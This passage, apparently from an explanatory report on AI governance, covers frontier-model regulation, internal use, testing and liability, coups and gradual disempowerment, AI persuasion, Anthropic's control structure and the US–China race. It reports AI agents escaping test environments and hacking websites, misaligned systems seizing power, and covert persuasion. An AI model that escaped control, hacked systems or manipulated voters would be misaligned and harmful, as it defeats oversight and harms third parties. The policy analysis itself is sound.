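Buying shares in foreign AI companies avoids that dispute. Norway already invests its oil revenue abroad and uses the returns for public services, and a fund that held AI shares would earn more when foreign AI companies did well at the expense of local workers. But a country with heavy debts and no oil revenue to spare can't easily buy enough shares. To give each citizen a useful payment, India or Nigeria would need far more capital relative to national income than Norway. They may also lose the export jobs,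 such as call-centre work, through which poorer countries have caught up with richer ones. They would then depend on richer countries to share some of the revenue, which no tax treaty obliges those countries to do.

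## Deciding who may build and release the most capable systems

Taxes and dividends distribute what AI produces after companies have built it, but governments can also decide who may build the most capable systems, and on what terms. To do that, a regulator must specify which systems the rule covers, when it applies, who tests the systems, and what happens when one fails.

### Which systems the rule covers

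Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest thing to measure. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at $10^{26}$. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, used the same threshold and also counted later substantial modifications, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A company can estimate its compute before training a model, so it knows in advance whether the rule will apply.

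But compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations today would take about $2.2 \times 10^{25}$ in two years, far below the American threshold, and would be just as dangerous. Legislators could lower the threshold every year, but the rules would then cover more companies each time.

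A threshold based on tested ability tracks danger more closely than one based on training compute. However, a model has to be tested to find out whether the rule covers it, and the result can depend on the testing software, as it did with GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The AI Act sensibly combines the two approaches. Training compute above a set line creates a presumption that the rule applies, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the line because of its benchmark results or number of users.

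Thresholds based on a company's size spare small firms the paperwork, but they can miss a company that has no customers yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a draft federal bill from June 2026 covered only developers with gross revenue above $50 million. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing would have been exempt, even if it had the best model. The July bill based its higher tiers on what a developer had spent on AI over the previous 36 months, which would cover such a laboratory.

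Legislators also have to define the harm they want to prevent. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a model helped 1,000 fraudsters steal $2 million each, the damage would total $2 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold. The June draft was better on this point because it did not require a single incident.

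### Why use inside the company matters

A rule can apply when training starts, when staff begin to use the model, or when the company releases it. Acting before training leaves no dangerous model for anyone to steal, but nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Release is easy to define, and it is when most outsiders can first use or misuse the model. But companies may use a model internally for months before release, which matters a great deal if the model speeds up AI research.

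The best evidence on how much AI speeds up AI development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment. The team examined performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing and staff, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

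The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders can't check the central claim.

The team found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, less than a year away. One company's progress on checkable tasks is limited evidence for that forecast, but waiting until release to regulate is a problem even if the forecast is wrong. A company that keeps a model in-house for six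 months while progressing at twice its old pace makes what used to be a year's progress before the rule applies.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company observes or expects such a speed-up. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Five days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had agreed with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

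If they had, nearly four months passed before Anthropic announced it. Under a voluntary policy, the delay has few consequences. If legal duties began on that date, a company would have a strong reason to delay recognizing it. The company's own analysis may also be too weak to rely on. In May, METR had reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged its conclusion inadequately supported, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with too small a sample.

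Internal use can also harm outsiders directly. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May and that company officials knew for weeks without disclosing it. Later disclosures included breaches of government websites during testing. A rule that starts at release does not cover models that a company is still testing.

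These incidents can also fall outside the definitions in reporting rules. State laws generally define a "critical safety incident" as one that causes actual harm, such as death or injury, or one in which the model deceives its developer to evade controls. A hijacked website may involve neither. The scope of Europe's duty to report serious incidents is uncertain, and the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* suggests that this may partly explain why OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

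### Who tests, and what follows a failure

Companies can test their own models fastest, but they profit when those models pass. Private assessors are more independent, though an assessor chosen and paid by the company may get more work by being lenient. Government testers avoid that conflict, but they need enough skilled staff. In the United States, this testing falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a testing requirement constrains companies only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to test their models. If five companies each released six models a year and CAISI could test only 12 properly, the other 18 would have to wait or be released after a superficial check.

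The institute argues that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* also proposes that the government test first, then hand over to approved private assessors if a healthy market develops. This order makes sense because a regulator that has done the tests itself can better tell whether a private assessor is doing them badly.

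A test is of little use if the regulator can't act on the result. But a single failure is a poor reason for a permanent ban, because dangerous models may be rare and test results are sometimes wrong. Suppose 2 in every 100 new models are too dangerous to release, and 90% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones fail a test. On average, 1.8 dangerous models and 4.9 safe ones will fail, so nearly three-quarters of the failures are false alarms. After a failure, the regulator should therefore pause the release and require a second, different test, and the developer should have a right of appeal.

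Liability rules let companies release models without prior approval but make them pay for the harm their models cause, which gives them a reason to look for dangers that no official thought of. Liability works badly for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a release has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage, and the company could pay at most $20 billion. The expected damage is $100 million, but the company's expected bill is only $20 million. A $50 million safeguard that removed the risk would be worth twice its price to society, but the company would save money on average by going without it.

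Compulsory insurance would help if insurers could price such risks. Courts would also need a standard for deciding when a developer is at fault and which harms its model caused. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises the blueprint it reviewed for stating liability as a single principle without working out these details.

### The rules as they stand

By December 2026 the United States had three serious federal proposals, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. The table shows them alongside the EU's Act and California's law.

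| Rule | Status | Who tests | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | The company, and the Commission if it chooses | Restrict or withdraw a model; fine the company |
| California's SB 53 | In force | The company | Fine the company for missing reports or for breaking its own published safety plan |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but with no binding federal safety standards |
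| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval that a model needs before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Set standards, block a release, limit how fast capabilities grow |

The EU has the strongest current powers. Since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission's powers apply only after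 the testing stage, when the incidents that prompted the investigations occurred.

California relies on disclosure. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* calls SB 53 the first enforceable American framework for the most advanced systems and says it starts with transparency to build evidence for later rules. Large developers must publish a safety plan and send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, which a rule covering only release would miss. Penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the maximum European fine of €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

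New York has the RAISE Act, and SB 315 has passed in Illinois, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. Companies complain that differing state laws are costly to follow, and the June federal draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but harmful on balance because it overrode so much state law. None of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws.

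The US government has also acted without waiting for Congress. On 12 June 2026, it suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Nationality is a crude test for misuse, since it excludes legitimate foreign users, such as a hospital in Toronto, while still admitting American criminals. The test makes more sense if the aim is to deny other states an advantage. The administration has since moved towards controlling models before release. In December, Hashim and colleagues described the MONITOR Act's licensing system as, in effect, a formal version of the administration's existing approach.

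Other American measures are less formal. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 29 September leading AI executives signed an accord on frontier model safety with President Trump, and that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. In the same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills. A White House task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. These steps took weeks instead of years, but a company can resume training or a president can drop an informal policy just as quickly.

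Two narrower bills deal with what happens inside companies. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Monitoring would at least give the government its own figures, so it would not have to rely on a company's redacted ones.

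### One model under two regimes

Suppose an American company called Northlight trains a model with $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations. It plans to release the model in July, but its staff start using it in January to help build the next one. The company's tests show that the model can break into poorly defended networks, but Northlight believes its safeguards will stop customers from using it that way.

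The AI Act has little effect until July. Northlight must notify the Commission if it means to sell the model in Europe, but under the Act's recitals, purely internal use does not count as putting a model on the market. In July the company does its own risk assessment and releases the model without asking for approval. The Commission can then test the model and order its withdrawal, but by then customers will have been using it for weeks or months.

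Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test the model in January, before staff began to use it. CAISI could require people to oversee the model's research, or limit how fast Northlight's models improve. In July the Commerce Secretary could block the release. If the model had broken into a supplier's server during testing in February, Northlight would be liable to the supplier even though nobody at the company intended the break-in. In Europe, it would be unclear whether Northlight had to report it.

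European customers might therefore get a model that is never released in the United States, and Northlight's next model would arrive later under the American rule. For a smaller model, the European rules would be stricter. At $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, the AI Act would still apply, but neither California's law nor the July version of the FRONTIER Act would.

All of this assumes that the SAFE AI Act is in force. Its emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. At twice the old pace, AI would advance as much in that time as it previously did in three years.

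### The case against prior approval

Requiring approval before release delays useful systems as well as dangerous ones. A model that can find flaws in software helps the people who repair them, but they cannot use it while it is under review. Regulators could give hospitals, banks and software maintainers early access under supervision. They could also promise a decision within, say, 60 days, but if a missed deadline counts as approval, an understaffed agency will approve models it has not examined.

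Requiring approval can also protect the companies that already dominate. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes up 0.2% of a $10 billion annual budget but 20% of a $100 million one. Tiers based on spending reduce this problem because smaller companies face lighter duties.

But incumbents may prefer weak rules to high barriers. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. Hashim favours strong regulation, but the episode is still a good reason for legislators to get technical advice from people the companies don't pay.

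The strength of the objection about foreign rivals depends on whether the rule applies only before release or also before internal use. Suppose American companies are seven months ahead of China's and each new model waits two months for approval. If research continues during the wait, every American product comes out two months late, and the lead in released products stays at five months. If companies also can't use each new model internally during the wait, and they need each model to build the next, the delays add up. After three models they could have lost six of the seven months. Rules on internal use are therefore the most valuable if AI is accelerating research, but they also shrink the lead the most. This makes them much easier to defend alongside an agreement with the rival.

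Open-weight models are the hardest to regulate. A licensing rule can stop a domestic company from publishing a model's parameters, but nobody can recall parameters once they are published, and a foreign company can publish its own without a licence. If the best open models are about seven months behind the frontier, blocking a dangerous ability in frontier models delays its spread by about seven months. The delay is worthwhile if somebody uses it, for example to repair software that people will be able to attack with the next open model.

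## Keeping power from gathering in a few hands

Even if regulators block every dangerous model, a safe and obedient one could still give its owner enormous power. Rulers need soldiers, police and officials, who might refuse an order, and workers, who produce something to tax, so they have a reason to treat all these people tolerably. Company owners depend on their staff in much the same way. If AI could do all these jobs, rulers and owners would lose that reason.

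Power could then become concentrated in two ways. A small group could seize it deliberately, or institutions could gradually stop depending on people without anyone planning it.

### Seizing power with few accomplices

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the first possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson starts with how people stage coups without AI. They need many helpers, and any helper might expose the plot. If each has a 1% chance of doing so, a plot with 500 helpers stays secret with a probability of

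$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.7\%$$

With ten helpers and AI systems doing the rest, the figure is about 90%.

The argument has three main premises. The first is that AI becomes able to do work that plotters would otherwise need other people to do, including fighting, hacking and planning. The second is that the AI serves the plotters. Leaders might replace their staff with systems that obey only them, someone might secretly train a model to be loyal to them, or a small group might have sole access to the most powerful abilities. The third is that nobody else can stop the plotters.

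If a company plots the coup, the third premise is the weakest, because the leading American companies were at most about two months apart in 2026, and a state with an army could probably defeat a company with so short a lead. The lead could grow if AI speeds up research and the company keeps its best model to itself. If a president plots the coup, no lead is needed, because the president already commands the army. The first premise is then the weakest, since robots can't yet occupy a capital or arrest an opposition. A president's coup becomes more plausible as armed forces automate, but legislatures can monitor and limit that automation.

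A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that plotters would have to trust their AI and could not easily use people to keep it in check, so misaligned systems might take power for themselves. This makes an attempted coup more dangerous for everyone, including the plotters. Better technical safety research could also make coups easier, by giving plotters systems they can rely on.

### Losing influence without a coup

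The second possibility could happen without anyone plotting it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today, partly because people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, but mainly because these systems need human work and thought. If AI replaces that work, there is less pressure on these systems to serve people. Trouble in one system then spreads to others. For example, a company that grows rich by replacing its staff might spend the money lobbying against rules that would protect them. All of this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked.

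The argument about the state rests on taxes, security forces and law. A government that taxes AI companies instead of workers has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Automated police don't refuse orders or sympathise with protesters. Laws that AI drafts and interprets could become too complicated for people to use without AI. Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to "rentier states", which rely on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their people.

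Norway is a partial counterexample. It was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive a change in where a government gets its money. But Norway still taxes wages and needs Norwegians to staff its army and ministries. No country has yet had a government that didn't need its people for taxes, soldiers or officials, so the effects are unknown.

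The weakest premise is that people would let this happen. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument includes only feedback that makes the problem worse and leaves out conflict, resistance and collective action. Fear of AI could cause political upheaval before the most capable systems arrive. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that any company or country that holds back falls behind its competitors, and that the winners can use their wealth to shape opinion and policy.

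Jedlička is right that a smooth, unopposed decline is unlikely. But strikes, tax revolts and mutinies all work by withholding something a ruler needs. Resistance would therefore weaken as the harm became more obvious. The argument is unconvincing as a forecast, but it is a good reason to protect people's influence while they still have it.

### How well AI changes people's minds

People who keep the vote could still lose power if whoever controls AI can change how they vote. The best evidence that AI can persuade is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI model, then rated their agreement again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about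 an unrelated topic, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Shift (points) | AI's advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. They later practised against the AI that had beaten them, and still lost by 4.1 points. The AI's main advantage was volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did, so false claims seem to persuade people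 about as well as true ones.

AI also raised more money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI by 21. But five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and after about four and a half months, the effect on donations was no longer detectable.

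These participants were paid to discuss politics with a chatbot, which people rarely do otherwise. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to what a manipulative company might do. They built a chatbot and gave it to 3,160 American voters. After four weeks of normal use, the chatbot began arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

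Eight weeks of covert influence moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the covert effect was detectable but a tenth as large as the open one.

The chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was meant to persuade never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news to encourage it. Brief mentions did little to persuade those who saw them. Participants also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

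A determined company could train a model to persuade instead of only changing its instructions, and the experiment covered one issue. Even 1 point could decide a close vote. If 60% of voters used the same chatbot and it moved 1% of them from one side to the other, the gap between the sides would change by 1.2 points. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects in a prominent election, where people hold firmer views. They also point out that covert persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's answers, so auditors could detect it by regularly asking the same questions.

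Open persuasion is the greater concern. Hackenburg and colleagues note that even if every campaign could use the best models, the developers would still decide which positions those models can be used to argue for.

### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

So it matters who controls the developers. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the sale. The buyers got very little control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

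| Group | What it controls | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Public shareholders | One vote per share | The founders |
| Seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except most board seats | No other shareholders, while at least three founders remain |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election of most directors | The founders and employees together |

The founders' votes come from a single share owned by a company called Founder LLC, according to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026). They can therefore keep control while giving away their other shares. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The trustees are not allowed to own Anthropic stock directly, so they don't profit when its price rises.

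Suppose the chief executive wants a new model to run most of the company's research, and the directors chosen by the trust think this is unsafe. These directors hold a board majority, so they can forbid it. Investors who disagree can't remove them, and neither can the founders alone. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders could overrule the trust with the employees' support. Employees who own shares might gain from faster research, so they are not impartial. If the founders and the trust both want to go ahead, only a government can stop them.

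*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) observes that this structure could protect long-term research from investors who want quick returns, but also leaves a small group in charge. The structure restrains investors much more than founders. It would also do little to prevent a coup, because someone who had secretly trained a model to obey them would not need to win a vote.

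### Handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about whether people should keep control. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, whose companies compete with Anthropic, argued for keeping humans in charge but didn't name Anthropic.

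Anthropic answered that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

The distinction is sound but may be hard to maintain. In *AGI and Democracy* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal describe how one kind of delegation could lead to the other. People might first let AI carry out tasks because it does them better, then let it choose which tasks matter, and finally let it set society's priorities. A city might begin with AI that schedules ambulances and end with AI that decides which hospitals to close.

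Being better at a task doesn't give anyone the right to rule. Rost takes this point from the philosopher David Estlund, who calls the mistake of thinking otherwise the "expert/boss fallacy". Legislatures already delegate decisions to experts, such as central bankers, but they can judge the results and take the power back. If an AI system were far more capable than the legislators, they might need its help to judge its own performance. As one remedy, *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes reserving some major decisions for people even when AI would be faster, because people lose the ability to deliberate if they stop practising it.

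### What each remedy blocks

Most remedies work better against one route than the other, and each has a cost.

| Remedy | Effect on a coup | Effect on gradual loss of influence | What it could make worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider access to computing and models | Ends a small group's sole access | Small | Misuse by criminals and terrorists |
| Limits on military and police use | Keeps people who can refuse orders | Keeps the state dependent on people | Defence against less restrained rivals |
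| Models that refuse unlawful orders | Denies plotters their helpers | Small | The power of whoever writes the rules |
| Transparency about internal use | Exposes plots inside companies | Shows how far people have been replaced | Theft of technical secrets |
| Public ownership | May help a ruler | Gives people a share of the income | The state's power over its citizens |

A government could widen access to the strongest models without opening them to everyone. It could give courts, opposition parties and independent auditors supervised access, while keeping dangerous biological knowledge away from the public. This would spread the ability to detect and resist a coup without making dangerous capabilities available to every criminal. But somebody has to choose who gets access, and a ruler planning a coup would want to make that choice.

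Training models to refuse unlawful orders is inexpensive, but copies of one model do not provide the same protection as many people. If 1,000 officers each have a 20% chance of refusing to fire on a crowd, about 200 will refuse. If one model controls 1,000 drones and has the same 20% chance of refusing, there is an 80% chance that none will refuse. Armed forces could reduce this risk by using models from several developers and requiring human approval for any use of force at home. Auditors would also have to look for hidden loyalties in the models. A ruler might still change the law and then give orders that are technically lawful.

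The main danger of public ownership is what Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. If people lose their wages and live on state payments, they depend on the state to keep serving their interests just when it needs them least. A fund that an elected government can't easily raid, or shares that citizens own directly, would reduce that dependence.

Limits on military and police use are the only remedy in the table that clearly works against both routes. Legislatures should set these limits early, because refusing to buy an automated police force is easier than disbanding one. Companies should also have to record who instructs their most capable models, and no single executive should be able to delete those records.

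### Whether democracies should allow AGI at all

All these remedies assume that somebody will build AGI. Lazar and Pascal object that democracies have skipped the question of whether anyone should. In a democracy, people are supposed to govern together as equals, yet a few people at a few companies are deciding to build a technology that would change everybody's life. Lazar and Pascal conclude that the public should first give a "democratic greenlight", and they cite human cloning as proof that societies can stop a technology. If the public said yes, the two would want a well-funded public developer alongside the private ones, because a company that consults the public still decides which questions to ask.

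Lawmakers can correct a mistake about most products later, but AGI might weaken the lawmakers themselves. The argument that companies don't need a vote before inventing things, and that elected legislatures can ban them whenever they like, is therefore much less persuasive for AGI than for most products.

Others emphasise what democracies could gain. ARI's *Future proofing governance in the age of AGI* argues that, with the right policies, advanced AI could make public services more efficient and bureaucracies more responsive. Lazar has since become more open to this possibility. Lazar's *Navigating the AGI Reckoning* still warns of AI-enabled authoritarianism but adds that AI may be "our best hope" of escaping the present decline of democratic institutions. In a paper on AI agents, Lazar writes that they "may be cure as well as cause", and that the urgent task is to rebuild those institutions.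 These benefits give the public reasons to consent, but its consent is still needed.

The practical objections are harder to answer. Countries gave up little profit or military advantage by banning human cloning. A vote in one country also wouldn't bind others, whose AGI could still affect everyone. And voters would need to know what they were voting on, but experts don't agree on whether AGI already exists. A legislature could avoid this last problem by voting on specific steps, such as whether a company may let AI systems train their successors without human approval.

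## Managing rivalry between states

A law that holds back AGI development binds only companies in the country that passes it. If a rival state continues development, the first country may face the same dangers with less power to influence them. Two governments can therefore end up racing even though both would prefer that neither did.

### The race as a game

Suppose two countries each decide whether to race towards AGI or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. A country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. If both race, each gets 2.

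A country scores one point more by racing than by not racing, whatever its rival does. Both countries therefore race and get 2 points each, although they would get 3 each if neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a type of game that two mathematicians at RAND devised in 1950.

Now suppose that an AGI built in a hurry could escape control, help terrorists or start a war, and that these dangers lower each country's expected payoff by 1.5 whenever either country races.

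| What happens | Payoff without the shared risk | Payoff with it |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| The country races alone | 4 | 2.5 |
| The country is left behind | 1 | −0.5 |
| Both race | 2 | 0.5 |

A country that races while its rival holds back now gets 2.5, less than the 3 it gets when both hold back, so neither gains by starting to race. But a mutual race is also stable, because a country that holds back alone gets −0.5 instead of 0.5. Each country does best by matching the other, so it has to guess what the other will do.

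If $q$ is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is the better choice when

$$3q - 0.5(1-q) > 2.5q + 0.5(1-q)$$

which means that $q$ must be above two-thirds. For any shared loss $L$ in this game, the required confidence is $1/L$. If the expected loss were 3, a one-in-three chance that the rival would hold back would be enough. If it were below 1, even complete trust would not be.

Verification matters because inspections that raised each government's confidence from 50% to 80% would change its best choice without changing the payoffs. If the governments thought the shared loss was small, each would still want to cheat, so an agreement would need penalties as well as inspections.

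Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give a more general condition. Countries are stuck in the dilemma if

$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c$$

Here $A$ is the value of reaching AGI first, $B$ is the value of coming second, $c$ is the shared loss, and $x$ is the chance that a cautious country beats a racing rival to AGI. If $A$ is 10, $B$ is 2 and $x$ is 20%, the left side is 2.4. If a credible promise to share the benefits raised $B$ to 6, the left side would halve to 1.2, and restraint could be stable at half the level of danger.

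In a second version, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, and each can threaten to race permanently if the other cheats. The threat works best while AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, because neither country can punish the other once it arrives. It also works better if both countries earn more in the meantime from developing AI cautiously than from racing. Whether they would is uncertain, since racing costs more but also brings better products sooner.

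Root (2026) starts with a bleaker model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. In Abraham and colleagues' model, by contrast, repetition can support restraint. Both RAND studies find that a large enough shared danger can make cooperation possible.

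Katzke and Futerman (2024) think the danger is already large enough. They argue that a technology powerful enough to give one country a decisive military advantage could also provoke a war between great powers, escape its developers' control or undermine democracy. The link is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether the prize or the danger is larger, and a government can believe in one while doubting the other. Suppose Washington puts the shared loss at 3 and Beijing puts it at 0.5. Beijing will race whatever Washington does, so Washington does better by racing too, with a payoff of −1 instead of −2.

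The race model can also mislead if one side isn't racing. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) note in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* that official Chinese statements focus more on economic benefits than on winning a race, although the Politburo has discussed AGI. If American officials assume that China is racing and speed up in response, they may give China a reason to start racing.

### Whether the first country to AGI keeps its advantage

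The case for racing depends on $A - B$, the gap between coming first and coming second. The fear behind it, as Jim Mitre of RAND described it to a US Senate committee in March 2025, is that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that completely disables a rival's ability to strike back (The Washington Times, 2025).

The strongest reason to expect a lasting lead is that AI could speed up AI research. If it made the leader's research ten times faster while the rival stayed at the old pace, the leader would make as much progress in nine months as the rival would in seven and a half years. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect fully automated research to let one country leap ahead this way. They add that governments can't base their security on the hope that this won't happen.

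History gives less support to the idea that a new technology can give one state a decisive military advantage. Negele and colleagues find that wonder weapons are rare and that most inventions don't suddenly change the military balance. Believers in a decisive advantage often cite the 1991 Gulf War, in which a technologically superior coalition quickly defeated what was then the world's fourth-largest army. Critics reply that Iraq's forces were also badly trained, poorly led and isolated.

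Nuclear weapons make a decisive advantage even harder to gain. If a country could fire 500 warheads in retaliation and its enemy could stop 99% of them, five would still get through. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not end this mutual vulnerability. He worries more that AGI will put weapons of mass destruction within reach of many more people.

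An economic lead may not last either. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) compares the race to build AGI to a sprint and the years of using it to a marathon. Jackson argues that the marathon will go to the country with the largest benefits after subtracting the harm from accidents and misuse. For example, suppose AGI brings every country 10 units of benefit a year, but the leader loses 4 of them to accidents. A country that adopts AGI two years later and loses only 2 units a year catches up at the end of the leader's eighth year, when both have gained 48 units ($6 \times 8 = 8 \times 6$).

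Jackson's argument holds only if the leading country lets the others keep competing. A leader that used its first two years to disarm its rivals or cut off their supply of chips would never face a long competition. The argument is therefore much stronger for trade and growth than for war.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that one state will suddenly gain a decisive lead, because AI will probably advance in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. Even a brilliant weapon design would still need testing and manufacture. A decisive lead is possible, but nobody has shown that AGI would bring one. Believing that it will is dangerous even if the belief is wrong, since a government that expects its rival to become invincible soon has a reason to attack before that happens.

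### Keeping a lead through export controls

The US government's main strategy is to stay ahead, partly by denying China the best chips. Chinese companies had gotten around the controls by renting chips in other countries and using them over the internet. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to close that gap.

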